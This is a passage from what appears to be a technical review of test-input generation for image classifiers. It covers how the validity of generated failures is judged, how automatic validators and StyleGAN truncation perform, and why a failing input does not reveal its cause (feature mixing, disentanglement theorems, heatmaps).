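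The oracle also can't show whether the step towards the anchor caused a failure, because an autoencoder slightly changes every image it reconstructs, even when the latent vectors are left alone. Kang and colleagues measured this effect for Sinvad. A classifier for ten ImageNet classes was right on 67.4% of the original test images. After the same images were encoded and decoded, its accuracy was 59.5% with an advanced variational autoencoder and 32.6% with a simple one. The genetic search of Maryam and colleagues guards against this by decoding the seed and checking the classifier's answer before changing it. Duan and colleagues' procedure compares the classifier's answer on the final image with its answer on the original photograph, so a failure could come from the reconstruction alone. Their VQ-VAE reproduces images better than a plain variational autoencoder does, which should make such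 failures less common. Decoding each seed from its unchanged latent vectors and classifying the result would show how many there are.

For every failure, the tester has the seed, the anchor, the length of the step, the decoded image and the classifier's new prediction. The tester also knows the exact direction of the step, but it mixes many differences between the two images, as Mimicry's blends do, and any of these differences could have changed the prediction.

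## Checking that a generated failure is valid

Researchers usually score a test generator by counting the inputs on which the classifier's answer differs from the expected label. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of generators that try to exercise as much of a network as possible, finds that the most common measure is the number of such inputs produced within a fixed budget.

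This count overstates how often the classifier is wrong, because it includes invalid images and images whose true class has changed. In one test by Riccio and Tonella, Sinvad started from a house number showing a 5 and ended with an image that people read as a 1. The classifier was right to stop predicting 5. A tester who looked for the cause of this "failure" might find that straightening the curves of a 5 changes the prediction, as it should. If the image showed no digit, the tester would be explaining how the network responds to meaningless shapes.

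### How many failures survive inspection

Maryam and colleagues ran their genetic search with a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model on five tasks: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes teddy bear and pizza. They generated 100 seeds for each combination of generator and task, kept those that the classifier assigned to the intended class, and searched from each one with a small and a large step.

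Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, then inspected the misclassified images. Two workers classified each image, choosing either the class it showed or an option such as "Not a handwritten digit". ImageNet has too many classes to list, so for those images workers chose from the expected class, the eight classes the classifier predicted most often, another real-world object and no real-world object. 364 people took part. Each survey included a question with an obvious answer, and the results include only answers from people who got it right.

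In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the small step and the second for the large one. In the average number of rounds, a search that found nothing counts as 250.

| Task | Generative model | Usable seeds | Misclassified | Average rounds | Judged valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 99 | 4 / 99 | 245 / 63 | 2 / 73 | 2 / 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 8 / 96 | 242 / 107 | 6 / 67 | 5 / 42 |
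| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 44 / 87 | 165 / 27 | 20 / 35 | 6 / 12 |
| SVHN | Autoencoder | 66 | 33 / 66 | 178 / 27 | 17 / 26 | 7 / 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 84 | 36 / 83 | 182 / 39 | 11 / 30 | 5 / 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 66 / 95 | 131 / 13 | 26 / 22 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 39 | 32 / 39 | 119 / 20 | 17 / 12 | 5 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 46 / 69 | 140 / 26 | 21 / 22 | 4 / 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 78 / 87 | 86 / 14 | 47 / 54 | 29 / 37 |
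| Teddy bear | Autoencoder | 14 | 14 / 14 | 14 / 1 | 11 / 14 | 9 / 9 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 85 / 85 | 98 / 26 | 63 / 71 | 23 / 23 |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 86 / 87 | 48 / 7 | 79 / 82 | 39 / 46 |
| Pizza | Autoencoder | 25 | 25 / 25 | 13 / 3 | 23 / 20 | 21 / 15 |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 87 / 99 | 173 / 48 | 77 / 86 | 36 / 44 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 71 / 73 | 84 / 13 | 70 / 73 | 65 / 63 |

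Added together, the searches produced 1,819 misclassified images. Viewers judged 1,177 of them valid, and 634, or about 35%, still showed the expected class.

The diffusion model's large-step search on house numbers has one of the worst yields of valid failures. The classifier read 95 of the 100 seeds as the intended digit, and the search turned all 95 into misclassifications in 13 rounds on average. But both viewers saw a house number in only 22 of the resulting images, and only 4 of those still showed the digit specified in the prompt. The small-step search found only 66 misclassifications, but 15 of them were confirmed mistakes.

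With the same generative model and the large step, all 87 usable CIFAR-10 seeds led to misclassifications. Of the resulting images, 54 were valid, and 37 of those had the right label. For pizza, all 73 usable seeds led to misclassifications, and all 73 images were valid, with 63 having the right label. Confirmed mistakes therefore made up 4% of reported failures for house numbers, 43% for CIFAR-10 and 86% for pizza.

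The classifier may account for part of this difference. Its accuracy was 95% on house numbers, 86% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet, and a weaker classifier can fail on images that have changed less. This would fit the DeepJanus experiment, in which crowdworkers recognised more of the weak network's failures than the strong one's. MNIST is an exception, because its classifier was the most accurate, at 99%, but its failures kept their label more often than the house-number failures did.

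No generative model was best on every dataset. On MNIST with the large step, the GAN produced 42 confirmed mistakes, the autoencoder 36 and the diffusion model 12. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple images give a diffusion model too little to work with, and that theirs, first trained on colour pictures, had to adapt to greyscale. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the diffusion model produced the most confirmed mistakes. They write that it produced up to 32 times as many as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, a difference of 32 and a ratio of about seven. They also write that nearly half of the valid pizza images lost their label. This is roughly true of the GAN's images, but with the large step only 10 of the diffusion model's 73 images lost theirs.

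Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation. The large step gave the diffusion model 11 fewer confirmed mistakes on house numbers but 8 more on CIFAR-10.

The diffusion model's settings may also have caused some images to stop matching their expected labels. Stable Diffusion's guidance scale controls how closely an image follows its prompt, which supplies the expected label. Maryam and colleagues set the scale to 3.5 for the seeds and 1.4 for the mutated images, and they say a lower value loosens the link to the prompt. Changing the scale also means that a mutated image can differ from its seed even if the mutation itself has almost no effect. This may partly explain why the small step caused the MNIST classifier to misclassify images 44 times with the diffusion model and only 4 times with the autoencoder.

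The percentages also depend on how disagreements between the two viewers are counted. If only one saw a digit, Maryam and colleagues kept the image in the total but didn't count it as valid, so 22 valid house numbers out of 95 gave 23%. The results don't separate images that both viewers rejected from images on which they disagreed. If they had disagreed on 40, for example, leaving those out would raise the figure to 22 out of 55, or 40%.

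Riccio and Tonella excluded images on which viewers disagreed. Viewers agreed on 74 of Sinvad's 100 house numbers, accepting 67 and rejecting 7, so Riccio and Tonella report that 90% were valid. Maryam and colleagues counted such disagreements in the total, which would give 67% for the same answers. The percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

### Why generators produce invalid images

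Riccio and Tonella's study is older and tested only one class per dataset, but it compares five generators that change images in very different ways. The fifth, Feature Perturbations, alters the output of a GAN's first layers. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images from handwritten 5s and 100 from house-number 5s, and all except DeepJanus also produced 20 from images of pizzas. Two people judged each image, and 220 people took part.

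In the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that were valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a GAN | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
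| DeepJanus | Curves | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Each family of generators can make an image invalid in a different way. Small pixel edits can add up to a large change. DeepXplore's brightness change turned some digits almost completely white or black. DLFuzz made smaller edits and had the highest share of valid images on every dataset.

Generative models can produce an incoherent image from an unusual latent vector. On ImageNet, viewers agreed about only half of Sinvad's images, and 60% of those were valid. Some of the rest looked like patchworks of unrelated parts. Feature Perturbations kept its internal values within the range seen in training, and all 20 of its pizza images were valid and still showed pizza. Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad's poor results are probably explained by its lack of such a limit. Maryam and colleagues' search includes a clamping step that sets a similar limit,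 and their preliminary experiments confirmed that this step was needed to keep images valid.

DeepJanus depends on how well its curves describe the input. The curves work well for pen strokes on a black background, but they reduce a photographed house number to a black-and-white outline.

A generated image can be valid without keeping its label, as Sinvad's house numbers show. Of the images that viewers agreed on, 90% looked like house numbers, but only 9% of these valid images still showed a 5. Sinvad's autoencoder learned to produce images that look like house numbers, regardless of which digit they show. Across the five tools, an average of only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

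### Automatic validators

Showing every image to two people is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Both validators that Riccio and Tonella tested use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder reconstructs images that resemble its training images better than those that don't, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is invalid.

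The validators differ in how they set the cut-off. DAIV, from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), needs a second dataset of images that don't belong to the task, such as clothing for a digit classifier. It uses the cut-off that best separates the two datasets. SelfOracle, first built to detect unusual scenes for self-driving cars, needs only the training images. It fits a probability distribution to their reconstruction errors, and the tester sets the cut-off by choosing what share of valid images may be wrongly rejected. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

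On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of images. This is weak evidence that they are useful, because most of the images were valid and a validator that accepted everything would also have scored well. On ImageNet, both validators did accept everything, so their 87% agreement there is the average share of images that people accepted.

The detailed counts are worse. Outside DeepJanus's house numbers, SelfOracle accepted all 65 images that people rejected. It rejected all but one of the DeepJanus house numbers on which people agreed, although they could read 46 of them. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, it rejected 60 images, all of which people considered valid, and accepted all 18 that people considered invalid. DAIV also accepted those 18.

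Riccio and Tonella explain that the validators respond to low-level features. A person can still read a handwritten digit with a little noise in the background, but the autoencoder reconstructs it badly because every MNIST training image has a plain black background. ImageNet, by contrast, contains so many textures and shapes that an autoencoder trained on it can reconstruct almost anything, including nonsense.

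Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its label. If a 5 has turned into an ordinary 6, the autoencoder will reconstruct it well. All of Sinvad's house numbers passed both validators, including those that no longer showed a 5.

*XMutant* (2025), which presents a test generator, still used SelfOracle to check images, citing SelfOracle's high agreement with people. Human viewers also reported which digit they saw. ChatGPT judged each altered film review five times, labelling it positive, negative or invalid.

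Another common substitute for human judgement is the distance between an image and its seed. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared Sinvad with two pixel-editing tools, DeepHunter and DeepFault, and with AdvGAN, which trains a GAN to produce disturbances that fool a classifier. They took 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured how many each tool could turn into misclassifications. They also measured LPIPS, a distance based on how a pretrained network represents two images, and treated a low value as a sign that the image was natural.

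On ImageNet, all of Sinvad's seeds ended in misclassifications, compared with 42.6% for DeepFault, the next highest. But Sinvad's autoencoder didn't work on large photographs, and its images were invalid, some of them completely black. Ranking the tools by failure count therefore put a broken generator first. Sinvad's average LPIPS distance did reveal the problem, at 0.94 against 0.22 for DeepHunter.

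Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that generators that cause more failures tend to produce less natural images. AdvGAN on MNIST was an exception, with the highest failure rate (99.1%) and the lowest LPIPS distance (0.12). LPIPS can detect a black square, but it doesn't test validity. A 5 in new handwriting may be far from its seed and still be a good 5, and a short distance doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct, which is also true of the drift measure used for LATTE.

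*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines automatic checks with human ones. Its tool, HiL-TV, compares each changed image with its original using 13 measures, including LPIPS-like distances and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. People label some of these image pairs, and a small classifier learns from the labels which combinations of scores indicate a valid change. The classifier then labels the new pairs it is confident about. When it is not confident about any of the remaining pairs, a person labels another batch and the classifier is retrained.

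Ghobari and colleagues got one of their two datasets from SmartInside AI, a company that looks for defects in power lines. The company used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow like Canada's to photographs from South Korea. Two trained labellers rejected distorted images, and the researchers dropped the images on which the labellers disagreed, about 13% of the total. Company experts then checked the images that had passed. A cracked insulator still had to look cracked, and the added snow could not look like a defect. Only 54.2% of the images on which the labellers agreed were valid.

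HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy on the power-line images when people labelled 19.5% of them. On a set of altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 48.8% to reach 96% accuracy and 82.1% to reach 99%. These accuracy figures include the images that people labelled, which the experiment treated as correct, so all the errors are among the automatic decisions. At 96% overall accuracy, about 5% of the automatic decisions were wrong on the power-line images and 8% on CIFAR-10.

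With equal amounts of labelling, HiL-TV was still at least 12.9 percentage points more accurate than validators based on a single measure, including the autoencoder method that Riccio and Tonella tested. Unlike that method, it can learn to detect a changed label, because its examples include such changes. But it needs human labels for each new dataset, and it needs more of them when the images are small and varied.

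Some generators still do not check whether the images they produce are valid. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) alters images with effects such as fog, blur and brightness changes, and calls an altered image a "corner case" whenever the network misclassifies it. It also drops the usual limit on how far the pixels may change, because fog or darkness affects the whole image. Retraining on these corner cases raised accuracy on other altered images by an average of 77.5 percentage points. The networks had learned to give such images their original labels, but they could do this even if people could no longer read the images, so the gain does not show that the corner cases were valid.

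### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

A generator can also try to avoid bad images in the first place. StyleGAN tends to make its worst images from unusual latent vectors, and truncation moves each vector towards the average one:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the original vector, w̄ is the average, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. If one coordinate of w is 1.2 and the average for that coordinate is 0.2, a ψ of 0.6 changes the 1.2 to 0.8. A ψ of 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and lower values usually make the images more realistic and more alike.

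Merabishvili and colleagues tested truncation on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with two search strategies. The first, style-mixing, builds on Mimicry. For example, it truncates the vector of a 5 and blends it with the vector of a rival class, 6. It then uses a binary search, repeatedly halving the range of possible blends, to find the smallest share of the 6 that changes the classifier's prediction. The blended image must also stay close to the truncated 5 in structure and pixel values.

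The second strategy, called first-flip, uses no rival. It lowers ψ from 1 in steps and stops at the first image that the classifier no longer assigns to the intended class. In one example, people rejected the original image, which the classifier had assigned to the intended class. With ψ at 0.55, people accepted the image and the classifier misclassified it.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of style-mixing, which lowers ψ separately for each seed until the seed's image passes a set of automatic checks. This let them keep seeds they would otherwise have discarded. These seeds tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so they are easier to turn into failures.

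For each setting, two annotators judged 25 images on which the classifier's answer had changed. They decided whether each image was a valid example of its class, without knowing which setting had produced it. This one question covers both validity and label preservation. The annotators discussed disagreements until they agreed, so no images were left out because of split decisions.

| Dataset | Strategy | Accepted out of 25 | Seeds used | Accepted per 100 seeds | Diversity |
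|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 11 | 504 | 2.2 | 0.194 |
| MNIST | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 455 | 4.4 | 0.152 |
| MNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 15 | 161 | 9.3 | 0.252 |
| MNIST | First-flip | 19 | 499 | 3.8 | 0.156 |
| FashionMNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 23 | 431 | 5.3 | 0.240 |
| FashionMNIST | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 24 | 392 | 6.1 | 0.166 |
| FashionMNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 22 | 169 | 13.0 | 0.214 |
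| FashionMNIST | First-flip | 25 | 93 | 26.8 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, no truncation | 13 | 275 | 4.7 | 0.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 17 | 158 | 10.7 | 0.383 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, adaptive | 13 | 255 | 5.1 | 0.421 |
| CIFAR-10 | First-flip | 16 | 266 | 6.0 | 0.386 |

The diversity column also uses LPIPS, but here as the average distance between accepted images, so higher is better. Merabishvili and colleagues report the number accepted per 100 seeds as the fault detection rate. They define that rate as the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong, but their figures match accepted failures divided by seeds.

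Moderate truncation helped most on MNIST, where it raised the number of accepted images from 11 to 20 but lowered diversity from 0.194 to 0.152. On FashionMNIST, people already accepted nearly everything, so there was little to gain. On CIFAR-10, the increase from 13 to 17 is small enough to be chance, though the search also needed far fewer seeds. The adaptive version needed many fewer seeds on MNIST and FashionMNIST with little or no loss of diversity, but it barely helped on CIFAR-10.

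According to the abstract, style-mixing has the higher fault detection rate, but according to the results section, first-flip is the most efficient. Each claim holds for some datasets. First-flip was by far the best on FashionMNIST, adaptive mixing was best on MNIST, and mixing with ψ at 0.5 had the best rate on CIFAR-10, with 16 accepted failures from 118 seeds. The study used 25 images per setting and two annotators, which is enough to support moderate truncation as a sensible starting point for StyleGAN on small images but not to settle which strategy is better.

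### When the label is meant to be ambiguous

All these checks assume that the seed's label is still correct for the generated input, which may not be true for boundary generators such as Mimicry. If an input from one of these generators no longer matches the seed's label, the test hasn't necessarily failed, but the tester needs another way to decide whether the classifier's answer is acceptable.

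Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero of being correct. The uncertainty lies in the input, so even a perfect expert couldn't remove it. For example, an ultrasound image may not contain enough information to show whether a patient has cancer, and the right answer is then a probability. A decision boundary, in contrast, depends on the classifier, so an image on it may be truly ambiguous, but it may also be a clear 5 or not a digit at all.

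Weiss and colleagues use the difference between clear and ambiguous inputs to identify real errors near a classifier's boundary. If clear 5s are on the left, clear 6s are on the right, and shapes that could be either are in a band between them, a well-trained classifier's boundary should run inside the band. If part of the boundary runs to the left of the band, the classifier mislabels the clear 5s between the boundary and the band as 6s. Adding these 5s to the training data should improve the classifier. Inside the band, either answer is defensible, and more training data may not help.

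An oracle for these tests therefore needs a probability for each class. Suppose an image is 60% likely to be a 5 and 40% likely to be a 6. Classifier confidences of 0.55 and 0.42 would be reasonable, while 0.02 and 0.97 would show far too much confidence in the 6.

The classifier's own confidence scores can't supply these class probabilities. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images for which a classifier's confidence was most spread out across digits, and considered only 18 of them potentially ambiguous. The others included invalid images and ordinary digits that the classifier handled badly. Their generator, AmbiGuess, therefore creates ambiguous images from an autoencoder's latent space without using the classifier under test, and assigns each image a probability for each class.

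Human viewers can provide probabilities too, but two per image are too few. If half of all people see a 5 and half see a 6, two viewers chosen at random will name the same digit half the time, making the image look unambiguous. Even with about 20 viewers per dataset, Weißl and colleagues found complex photographs hard to assess, and suggest adding large language models as judges. They also describe a harder, little-studied case at the edge of the task's domain, where an image stops belonging to any class.

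## Why a failing input does not reveal its cause

Suppose people agree that a generated face is wearing glasses, but a glasses detector outputs "no glasses". The detector is wrong, but the tester doesn't yet know why. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, points out that test generators can expose failures without identifying which features of the input led to them.

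### Several features change together

Imagine a detector that responds to three features of a face with glasses: frame thickness g, eyebrow height b and brightness of the lighting l. Each is measured from the seed image, where all three are 0. The detector computes

logit = 1 + 2g − 1.5b − l

A logit is a raw score that a network converts into a confidence. Here a positive logit means "glasses". The seed's logit is 1, which gives a confidence of about 73%.

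One step of a search then makes the frames slightly thinner, raises the eyebrows and brightens the light, moving (g, b, l) to (−0.15, 0.4, 0.3). The logit falls to 1 − 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the detector outputs "no glasses".

A second detector ignores the frames and the lighting and computes 1 − 3b. It also gives 1 on the seed and −0.2 on the failing image. The table shows what each detector would output if the tester kept only some of the changes.

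| Changes kept | Logit of 1 + 2g − 1.5b − l | Logit of 1 − 3b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Frames | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Eyebrows | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Lighting | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Frames and eyebrows | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Frames and lighting | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Eyebrows and lighting | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| All three | −0.2 | −0.2 |

No single change or pair of changes flips the first detector's answer, but changing the eyebrows alone flips the second's. The search produces only the first and last rows, which are identical for both detectors, so the same failing test is consistent with two different faults. These faults also need different repairs, since training on more varied lighting might help the first detector but would do nothing for the second.

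More test images can fill in the missing rows, but the number needed to cover every combination doubles with each added feature. One extra image with only the eyebrows raised would distinguish these two detectors, and all combinations of three changes take just 2³ = 8 images. The GAN that Maryam and colleagues used for digits has 100 latent coordinates, which gives 2^100 combinations, or more than 10^30.

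If the effects add up, as in these formulas, and the tester can read the logit, the seed plus one image per feature is enough to measure each effect. In real networks, the effects may not add up. For example, bright light might matter only when it reflects off a lens, and testing the light and the lenses separately would miss that.

Undoing one change at a time is also practical, and it works on the failing image above. Undoing any of the three changes restores the first detector's answer, while only undoing the eyebrow change restores the second's. But this method can mislead when the search has gone too far. If the step is twice as long, the first detector's logit is −1.4. It is still −0.8 after the tester undoes either the frame change or the lighting change, and −0.2 after undoing the eyebrow change. The tester might conclude that none of the features matters, when raised eyebrows alone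 would have caused the failure, and so would thinner frames with brighter light. Failures close to the decision boundary are therefore easier to explain, which favours searches like Sinvad's that work back towards the seed.

Following the classifier's score makes the mixing worse. The fastest way to lower the first detector's logit is to change all three features at once, in proportion to their weights. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, show this with a classifier that detects blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which blond hair tends to go with being female and wearing makeup. An editing method that moved straight towards the decision boundary changed hair colour, gender and makeup in one edit.

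### Latent coordinates need not match human concepts

The eight images are easy to make only if the generative model has separate controls for frames, eyebrows and lighting. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a model cannot learn such controls from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

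Their theorem concerns images that come from two or more hidden factors z1, z2, …, zd. It assumes that the factors are statistically independent, so that their joint density is a product:

p(z) = p(z1) · p(z2) · … · p(zd)

For any such distribution, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that leave the distribution unchanged but mix the factors, so that almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. For every generative model with perfectly separate controls, there is therefore another with completely mixed controls that produces the same images equally often. The images alone don't determine which model a learner should recover.

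A small case shows how this works. Take drawings of a digit that vary only in slant s and stroke thickness t, which are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. Now define two new controls:

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2

The new controls, u and v, are also independent and follow a standard bell curve. Since s and t can be calculated from u and v, a model with the new controls can make every drawing that the old one could, with the same frequency. But raising u by 1 raises both slant and thickness by about 0.71. An ordinary variational autoencoder assumes this same kind of bell curve, so that assumption gives no reason to prefer s and t to u and v. The theorem also covers distributions without this symmetry, such as uniform ones, though the scrambling function is then more complicated than a rotation.

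The proof applies only to independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also doesn't rule out success in practice, because real images may have a structure that a suitably designed model can exploit. To see how often that happens, they trained more than 12,000 autoencoders with six methods on seven datasets, repeating every setting from 50 random starting points. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest was due to chance. Copying the best settings from a different dataset and a different measure of disentanglement did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time. A tester without labels could therefore train a well-disentangled model by luck and be unable to tell.

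Labels distinguish t from u and v. If somebody measures the stroke thickness in each drawing, t matches the measurements by itself, while u and v each match only partly. According to *Position* (2026), Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can recover the factors using an additional observed variable, if that variable affects the factors' distribution in a restricted way.

Pairs of images can replace labels. Two drawings with the same thickness but different slants differ in only one of the controls s and t, but in both u and v. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that a learner can recover the factors from such pairs if it knows how many factors changed, even if it doesn't know which. The proof assumes unlimited pairs that are varied enough to single out every factor. In practice, such pairs could come from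 nearby video frames, since some things in a scene stay the same between them. The researchers' practical method estimates how many factors changed, and it reliably learned disentangled representations on several benchmark datasets.

Built-in structure is a third way out. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require each factor to affect the image in its own direction. If one lists the pixel changes caused by a tiny change in one factor, and does the same for another factor, the two lists must be at right angles:

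(∂f/∂zi) · (∂f/∂zj) = 0 for i ≠ j

Here f is the function that turns factors into an image. Right angles alone aren't enough to identify the factors, because if slant and thickness have equally strong effects at right angles to each other, so do u and v. Simon and colleagues therefore also require that each factor has a limited range and that every combination of values can occur. The possible drawings then fill a square whose sides run along s and t, which rules out u and v. Under these and some technical conditions, they proved that the factors can be recovered without labels, except for their order and scale.

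They tested this on artificial data built to meet the conditions, with three, six or nine factors. Models trained to keep the effects at right angles often nearly recovered the true factors, while unconstrained models failed. Photographs of faces are harder because some combinations, such as a woman with a full beard, hardly ever occur. Bender and colleagues encountered the rotation problem even on a synthetic dataset. Their unsupervised method recovered the foreground and background colours but mixed up the two directions in which the object could move.

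The theorem matters less to a tester who is willing to label images. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) describes training a simple linear model to predict a labelled attribute, such as hair length, from StyleGAN2's latent vectors, then moving the vectors in the direction that changes the prediction. The study also adjusted the directions to reduce their overlap, and produced grids of faces that vary in hair length and skin tone. This method only works for features that somebody has labelled. If the detector's weakness is eyebrow height and nobody has labelled eyebrows, the tester has no direction for changing eyebrow height.

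### The generative model adds changes of its own

A generative model also learns which features go together in its training images, so editing one feature can change another. Suppose people with raised eyebrows in those images usually have their mouths open. Raising the eyebrows by 0.4 might then also open the mouth by 0.4. A detector with the logit 1 − 3m, where m is how far the mouth is open, gives −0.2 on the edited face, and the tester wrongly attributes the failure to the eyebrows. Making all eight images wouldn't correct the mistake, because the mouth would be open in all four with raised eyebrows.

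Such side effects are common in face editing. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that when an existing method, ACE, made young faces look old, it left dark patches on some women's chins. Beards are correlated with age in photographs of men, and the edit had added traces of beard to the women's faces. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), an edit towards "male" removed makeup but kept long hair, because CelebA includes men with long hair.

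When an edit contradicts the correlations in its training data, the same method suppresses the edit and keeps the original features. So if a tester requests an unusual combination of features and the classifier's prediction stays the same, the classifier may be robust, or the image may not have changed.

Large commercial models can also produce some requested attributes too rarely. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Imagen 3 to make aerial images with different scenes, seasons and weather. The researchers requested these attributes in equal proportions, but the images came out unbalanced, so they had to edit some of them to add the rarer attributes.

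Checking that an edit moved the intended control doesn't show which change in the picture caused the failure. Bender and colleagues studied a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. One of the directions that changed its answer was automatically labelled "tracks". Many edits in this direction recomposed the whole scene as a view down a receding track, often without any railway car, rather than adding rails to the picture. The classifier called the empty track a freight car. The rails, the viewpoint or the missing car could each have contributed, and the researchers acknowledge that their check confirms only that the intended control moved.

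Even a clean edit may not represent a real-world change. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) points out that changing how fluid around a lung looks in a medical image is not the same as changing the patient's disease, and that the edited findings may not match any realistic case.

One safeguard is to check whether an edit also changed other features. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used text prompts to change the apparent sex of people in photographs, filtered the results, and had annotators judge both sex and other attributes, such as blond and grey hair. These checks catch many bad edits, but only in the attributes they cover. The filter was also designed not to reject images solely because the makeup had changed, so a classifier that responds to makeup could appear to respond to sex.

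Another option is to avoid synthetic images. *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (2021) used a GAN's latent space to find pairs of real photographs that were similar except for perceived gender. Real photographs contain no editing mistakes, but a close match may not exist, and two photographs that are close in the latent space can still differ in ways it doesn't capture.

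### Heatmaps show where, not what

A heatmap, or saliency map, highlights the pixels that most influenced a classifier's output. It requires only the failing image and access to the classifier, but it may not show which feature in those pixels mattered. If the heatmap for the misread face is bright around the eyes, the detector could be responding to the glasses frames, the height of the eyebrows or the shadow beneath them, because all of these affect the same pixels.

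*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of a bird species classifier. Its heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body, whichever species it recognises, but don't show whether the classifier used colour, texture or shape.

People find it hard to work out what a network relied on, even with a heatmap. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at heatmaps from networks that could use either a picture or its caption, and judged which mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

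Heatmaps can also draw attention away from the real cause. In the user study in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw heatmaps mentioned parts of the object, such as legs and tails, more often than people who didn't, and mentioned colour and background less often. Someone looking at a heatmap with a bright patch around the eyes might therefore overlook the lighting, which affects the whole image.

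Heatmaps are more useful when the location itself reveals the cause. If a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a bright patch over the watermark is nearly a full explanation. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, concludes that heatmaps can help people understand a model's errors when the causes are tied to a place in the image, but are of little use alone when the location doesn't show which feature matters. It describes combining heatmaps with concept-based methods as promising.

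Zohdinasab compared low-level explanations of failures with maps that arrange failures by features, such as those of a handwritten digit. The two often explained the same failure differently but complemented each other, so she recommends using both. In 28% of cases, however, the software engineering experts who judged the explanations found none of them useful.

### From a changed feature to a defect

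Even if the tester overcomes these difficulties and learns that raised eyebrows make the detector miss the glasses, the developers don't know what to fix. The weight of −1.5 could have come from training photographs that rarely pair glasses with raised eyebrows, from wrong labels, or from a network that is too small.

Chen and colleagues faced this difficulty when they compared two accurate glasses detectors and found that one relied more on irrelevant features. They suggest that this detector may have adapted less well because they froze its backbone, the main part of the network, instead of retraining it for the task. But the detectors also differed in architecture and earlier training. Separating the effects of three such differences would take eight networks, one for each combination, just as three changed features take eight images.

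Knowing which feature a classifier depends on doesn't show where in the network that dependence lies. Bender and colleagues tried to repair a hair-colour classifier by deleting the direction that represented an irrelevant feature. This removed 23% of the remaining error, averaged over groups of images, while retraining the classifier on edited images removed 71%. They explain that the network stores a concept in several overlapping directions, so deleting one leaves the others in place.

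Panev and colleagues tested one suspected defect, a shortage of training images, by trying to repair it. They trained three types of vehicle detector on three aerial datasets and tested the nine resulting models on images they had generated. All nine models were weak on urban scenes, seven on industrial scenes and two on desert scenes. The researchers then added real photographs of each model's weak scenes to its training data. Average precision, a score that rewards finding vehicles without false alarms, rose by 1.7 to 13.4 percentage points for eight models and by 0.9 for the ninth. In most cases, it rose most on the types of scene they had added. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images from other datasets often made two of the three detector types worse.

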